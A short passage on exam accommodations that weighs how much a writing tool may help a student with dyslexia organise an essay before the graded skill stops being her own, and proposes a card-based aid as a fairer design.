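The criteria conflict over structure. Dyslexia can make it hard to keep a long text in order, so Farah has a reason to ask for help that Owen lacks. But the examiners are marking how well she organises an argument, and if the tool organises it for her, this part of her grade is as false as it would be for Owen. A better tool would show her the first sentence of each paragraph on a card, read the cards aloud and let her rearrange them. This would make the order easier to see without choosing it for her, much as an exam reader may count the sides of a shape but not call it a pentagon.
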